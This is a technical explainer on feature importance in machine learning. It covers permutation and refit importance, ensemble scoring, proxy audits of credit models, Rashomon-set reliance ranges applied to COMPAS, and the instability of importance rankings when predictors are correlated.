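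In the solar study, shuffling all the radiation predictors as a group would show how much the forecasts depend on radiation, without dividing the importance between global and direct radiation. But cloud cover and humidity are also related to radiation, so this could still produce unrealistic weather. A larger group would reduce this problem but reveal less about any particular predictor. Groups with more members also tend to score higher, so the ranking depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, as it does with cluster counts.

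### How the quality of the model affects the scores

Model error affects some tests more than others. Paillard and colleagues recommend scoring an ensemble instead of averaging its members' scores, and they explain why the benefit depends on the test. Refitting compares two different models, each with its own excess error, and the difference between those errors distorts the score. Permutation uses the same model twice, so most of the excess error cancels.

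For refitting with squared error, they show that scoring the ensemble multiplies the systematic error by

$$r + \frac{1-r}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $r$ is the correlation between their predictions. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce the systematic error to 55% of its size.

The tests used three simulated problems with 20 predictors and 512 cases, repeated 100 times. For neural networks, scoring the ensemble made refit scores more accurate and separated relevant from irrelevant predictors better in all three problems. It also improved Shapley scores but made almost no difference to conditional permutation scores.

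They then used ten boosted models to predict body mass index in 46,382 people from the 50 blood proteins most strongly related to it. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. It assigned clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the team averaged the individual models' importance scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

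Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared model families directly by running the same tests on six methods. Two were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a dataset's labelled cases as input and make predictions without further training. The others were three kinds of boosted trees and the elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. The simulation had 48 settings with 50 datasets each. The settings varied in sample size (200 or 1,000), number of predictors (10 or 50), correlation between predictors (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and form of the outcome. The true importance of the predictors was always known.

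The results for nonlinear outcomes depended on the test:

| Test and measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone: share of relevant predictors found | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Refitting: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Shapley (SAGE): rank correlation with the true scores | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models were clearly better than the boosted trees on the first test, somewhat better on the second and no better on the third, which covered only the settings with ten predictors. They predicted more accurately for every form of outcome, so better predictions didn't always mean better importance scores. One difficult setting had 50 predictors, 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of interactions. In that setting, refitting found 75% of the relevant predictors with boosted trees but only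 67% and 57% with the foundation models.

The elastic net did well on linear outcomes, but only about half of the relevant predictors were identified from its refit scores when the outcome was nonlinear, because importance scores can't reflect relationships that the model can't represent.

The comparison may be unfair to the boosted trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned them once with all the predictors and kept the same settings for every refit. Settings that suit 50 predictors can make a model with one predictor overfit badly, which lowers that predictor's score. The same could happen in the solar study if an analyst dropped predictors without retuning each method.

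## What a ranking shows about a model's reliance on its inputs

Readers of an importance ranking may take a high rank to mean any of four things:

1. This trained model depends on the predictor.
2. This training method tends to use the predictor.
3. The data hold information in the predictor that no other predictor holds.
4. Changing the predictor in the world would change the outcome.

Burk and colleagues similarly distinguish between a feature's importance to a fitted model, to a learning method and to the process that generated the data. They add that importance does not imply a causal effect.

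A predictor can be important by one of these tests but not by another. In the example with the twins $X_1$ and $X_2$, shuffling one twin raises the model's error from 1 to 3, but retraining without it raises the error only to 1.19. The model depends heavily on that twin, although the other twin holds most of the same information. Bladen and colleagues describe this as the difference between importance to a model and importance to the prediction task.

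| Claim | Measures that bear on it | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model depends on the predictor | Permutation importance and accumulated local effects for this model; split improvement and selection counts only weakly | Change the predictor case by case and record how the predictions change |
| This training method tends to use it | Selection counts; split improvement averaged over many fits | Retrain on new samples and measure permutation importance in each model |
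| The data hold information in it that no other predictor holds | Refit importance; conditional permutation | Repeat with several well-tuned model families and new test data |
| Changing it in the world would change the outcome | None of these measures on its own | Run an experiment, or justify causal assumptions about the existing data |

Refit importance is missing from the first row because it compares two models. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) call it "algorithm reliance" and point out that it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the predictor.

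The claim about unique information also depends on having a good model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, warn that importance scores give insight into the data-generating process only under certain conditions. Burk and colleagues suggest approximating the best possible prediction function by searching over several kinds of model and their settings.

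### What selection counts and split improvement can support

A high selection count is good evidence that the training method tends to use a predictor, but weak evidence about any particular model. If 300 of 360 fits kept a predictor, the fit a forecaster uses today could be one of the other 60, which don't depend on it.

A fitted model may include a predictor but hardly depend on it. In an ordinary regression with 3,200 cases, the AIC favours adding any predictor that lowers the squared error by more than about 0.06%. The five-step cap in the solar study makes such trivial selections less likely but doesn't show how much each selected predictor contributed. Fisher and colleagues likewise note that inclusion in a lasso model shows that the model uses a predictor, but not how much.

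Split improvement is calculated from the model's own trees, so a positive score shows that the model splits on the predictor. The size of the score is less informative because splits that fit noise also increase it. Bakker and colleagues averaged the scores over all their fits, so their published ranking doesn't describe any single model.

Neither measure supports a causal claim. Global radiation ranks first in six of the seven solar lists, but this input is a forecast. Raising that input by 100 watts per square metre would change the corrected forecast but not the actual sunshine.

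### Importance and causal effects

Readers are more likely to mistake importance for causation when people can change the predictor, or when a high score seems to identify a cause of disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a 2015 example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Those patients typically received more aggressive care, which the model didn't take into account. Asthma could rank highly in such a model and improve its predictions, but that wouldn't show that asthma protects patients.

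An important predictor can also stand in for something the data don't record. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease.

Fisher and colleagues worked out when permutation importance does have a causal interpretation. They define model reliance as a ratio:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the predictor shuffled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

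A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Let $T$ be 1 for patients who receive a treatment and 0 for the others, and let $C$ be their other recorded characteristics. The result requires three conditions:

- The model gives the true average outcome for every combination of $T$ and $C$.
- Among patients with the same $C$, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.
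- Every such group has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

With squared error, the reliance on the treatment is then

$$MR = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{1}\Big[E(\text{effect} \mid T=t)^2 + \text{Var}(\text{CATE}(C) \mid T=t)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the outcome that $T$ and $C$ leave unexplained, and $\text{CATE}(C)$ is the average treatment effect among patients with characteristics $C$.

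Even under these conditions, the ratio is not the size of the effect. Suppose half the patients receive the treatment, so $\text{Var}(T)$ is 0.25, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. A treatment that raises everyone's outcome by 1 gives a reliance of 1.5. A treatment that raises it by 1 for half the patients and lowers it by 1 for the rest also gives 1.5, if $C$ shows which half each patient is in. If only 1% of patients receive the treatment, the reliance falls to 1.02, although the treatment's effect on each patient is unchanged.

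### Does a low rank mean the model hardly uses a predictor?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's credit score depends on applicants' age. The length of their credit history is a proxy for age, with a correlation of 0.9. Income and debt are independent of each other and of age and credit history length. The table gives permutation importance for three invented scoring formulas, assuming that each is correct for its lender's applicants and that all four predictors have a variance of 1.

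| Scoring formula | Age | Credit history | Income | Debt | Age and history shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 age + 0.5 history + 0.7 income − 0.6 debt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.90 |
| history + 0.7 income − 0.6 debt | 0 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 income − 0.6 debt, minus 2 for the 2% of applicants over 70 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Age ranks below income and debt under all three formulas. An auditor who saw only these rankings would be wrong to conclude that any of the models makes little use of age, and the reason is different for each model.

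With the formula that uses both age and history, the credit is split between them, so each gets a modest score. Shuffling them together raises the error by 1.90, about twice as much as shuffling income does.

**Credit history length acts as a proxy for age.** The formula without age doesn't use it directly, so age's importance score of zero is correct. But an applicant whose age is one standard deviation higher has, on average, a credit history 0.9 standard deviations longer, and therefore a result 0.9 points higher. With the formula that uses both inputs, the difference is 0.95 points. The gap between older and younger applicants is almost the same in the two formulas, although age has an importance score of 0.50 in one and 0 in the other.

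**The predictor matters for only a few cases.** An applicant loses 2 points for being over 70, as many as for having an income almost three standard deviations lower. Permutation importance averages over all applicants, and only 2% are over 70, so the predictor's importance score is small.

One direct test for these problems is to change each applicant's age, keep everything else the same, and record how the score changes. The auditor should look at the largest changes and the number of decisions that would be reversed, as well as the average change. This test would detect the direct use of age, including the penalty for applicants over 70. The changed ages should stay realistic, since the model's score for a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history may mean little.

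Age and its proxies can also be tested as a group. Shuffling them together shows how much the deployed model depends on the information they share, even if its formula uses only the proxy. Retraining without any of them shows how much accuracy the lender would lose by giving up that information, but the result applies to a new model, not the deployed one.

A group test can't detect a proxy that the auditor left out of the group, and choosing the group is partly a legal or moral judgement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of prior convictions, which can be a reasonable predictor of reoffending and also a proxy for race where arrest rates are unequal. An auditor can avoid listing proxies by comparing the scores of older and younger applicants who are alike in every legitimate respect. If the auditor counts too many predictors as legitimate, the comparison becomes superficial because it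 removes the differences that the proxies cause.

### The range of reliance across good models

Testing one model shows nothing about an equally accurate model that another analyst might have trained. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose model class reliance, the range of reliance across all the models that predict about equally well. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$.
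2. Keep every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : E\,L(f) \le E\,L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

3. Find the lowest and highest reliance on the predictor among these models:

$$\text{lowest} = \min\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}, \qquad \text{highest} = \max\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}$$

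The set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ is called a Rashomon set, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

In the example with the twins, let the class be all linear formulas and the tolerance 10% of the lowest possible error. Reliance on $X_1$ then ranges from 1.2 to 6.1, and reliance on $X_3$ from 4.2 to 6.0. The correct formula has a reliance of 3 on $X_1$ and 5.5 on $X_3$. Every good model relies heavily on $X_3$, but some barely use $X_1$ and others rely on it more than on $X_3$. A ranking from one model can't show how much the reliance on each input varies among good models.

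A high minimum means that every good model in the class relies heavily on the predictor. An analyst can drop the predictor with little loss in predictive performance if the maximum is low, because no good model then relies on it much.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained models to predict its violent-recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models were flexible regressions with five predictors, and the tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated error. The table gives the reliance on two groups of predictors, where the predictors in each group were shuffled together.

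| Predictors | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three predictors raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and possibly none, while the other predictors play a larger one. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, which makes this difference less certain.

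The conclusion also assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Outsiders can't check this assumption. The number of prior offences is grouped with the other predictors, although it can be a proxy for race. The result is therefore evidence against a large role for race and sex beyond the other three predictors, but not against racial information entering the score through criminal records.

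Finding the exact range is difficult for complex models, and Fisher and colleagues left the problem open for neural networks. For simple models, an algorithm can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did this for small decision trees and found that, on the COMPAS data, predictors based on prior offences had a high maximum importance, so they were very important to some good trees. On another dataset, two predictors had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum, which means they were the most important in every good tree.

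A range of reliance doesn't show how many models rely heavily on a predictor. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticises model class reliance for giving only the possible values and no estimate of importance. Adding a selection count partly remedies this. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) reports both the range of reliance and the number of good models that include each predictor. When reliance is equal, it treats the more frequent predictor as more important. A sample of 400 models gave almost the same frequencies as the complete set.

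A wide range also lets an analyst choose a convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this "explanation hackability". Its score takes the predictor that appears most often in the top $k$ of near-optimal models, and measures the share of those models that leave it out. But the score is zero whenever all the models have one predictor in common in their top $k$. The 21 electrospinning models, if they counted as equally good, would score zero because they all rank concentration first, even though they disagree about whether flow rate comes second or last.

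### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

When equally good models order two predictors differently, every ranking has to give something up. Caraker and colleagues prove this using three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one predictor a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model, so retraining doesn't change it.
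- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of predictors in order, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one model scores predictor $j$ above predictor $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two predictors above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it ranks $j$ above $k$ for both models. But because it is faithful, it must rank $k$ above $j$ for the model that scores $k$ higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts $k$ above $j$.

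Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The main theorem assumes nothing about how the models work except that two of them have opposite orders.

Such models are easy to find when predictors are correlated. In the twins example, a formula with coefficients of 1.4 for $X_1$ and 0.6 for $X_2$ has an error of about 1.03, compared with 1 for the correct formula. Swapping the coefficients reverses the ranking and leaves the error unchanged.

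### How often rankings flip

In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cells, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of the comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Part of the instability came from the evaluation, because each model had its own test set. When Caraker and colleagues kept the training and test data fixed and changed only the random seed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435, although the most unstable pair still changed order about half the time.

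They also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% among the rest.

A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more predictors have more pairs, which probably explains much of that difference. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also raise the figure. A pair whose order is reversed in only 5% of models would still exceed the threshold about 8% of the time, and a large dataset has many pairs that could do so.

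Highly correlated predictors make a ranking unstable only if they are also similarly important. In the breast cancer data, average cell area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

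More training data may also help. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites Poiret and colleagues' (2023) finding that explanations from equally good models tend to become more stable as the training data grow. Even with more data, two truly interchangeable predictors would have no correct order.

These flips can matter to individuals. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 models and 10,000 loan applications, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

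### Averaging and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness as a remedy. An analyst trains at least 25 models with different random seeds, averages each predictor's SHAP scores, and reports a tie if the difference between two averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate among correlated predictors from 18.7% to 3.7%.

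Averaging worked less well for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data. The flip rate was 45% for single models, 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 would contain the same ones. By the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120 models to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5%. The averages over all 50 models were 0.940 for perimeter and 0.901 for area, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors, so an analyst following the procedure should report a tie.

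A tie means the models don't provide enough evidence to order the two predictors, not that both are unimportant or exactly equal. In the audit example, reporting age and credit history as tied would be more useful if the auditor also tested them as a group.

The averaged ranking describes what the training method tends to use. It may not match the deployed model, which could rely almost entirely on one of two tied predictors. An auditor of that model has to score it separately.

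Under the theorem, a ranking of one deployed model can still be faithful and complete, because it doesn't have to hold for any other model. But it is faithful only to the chosen score. A ranking by split count can match a model's split counts perfectly and still misrepresent how much the model's predictions depend on each predictor.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that a SHAP audit of a single model is no better than a coin flip when a proxy and another predictor are highly correlated and similarly important. That is true of conclusions about the training method, since training with another random seed could reverse the order of the two predictors. But two auditors who apply the same measure to the same deployed model and test data will get the same ranking, apart from any randomness in the measure. If the lender retrains the model, the auditors need to test it again.
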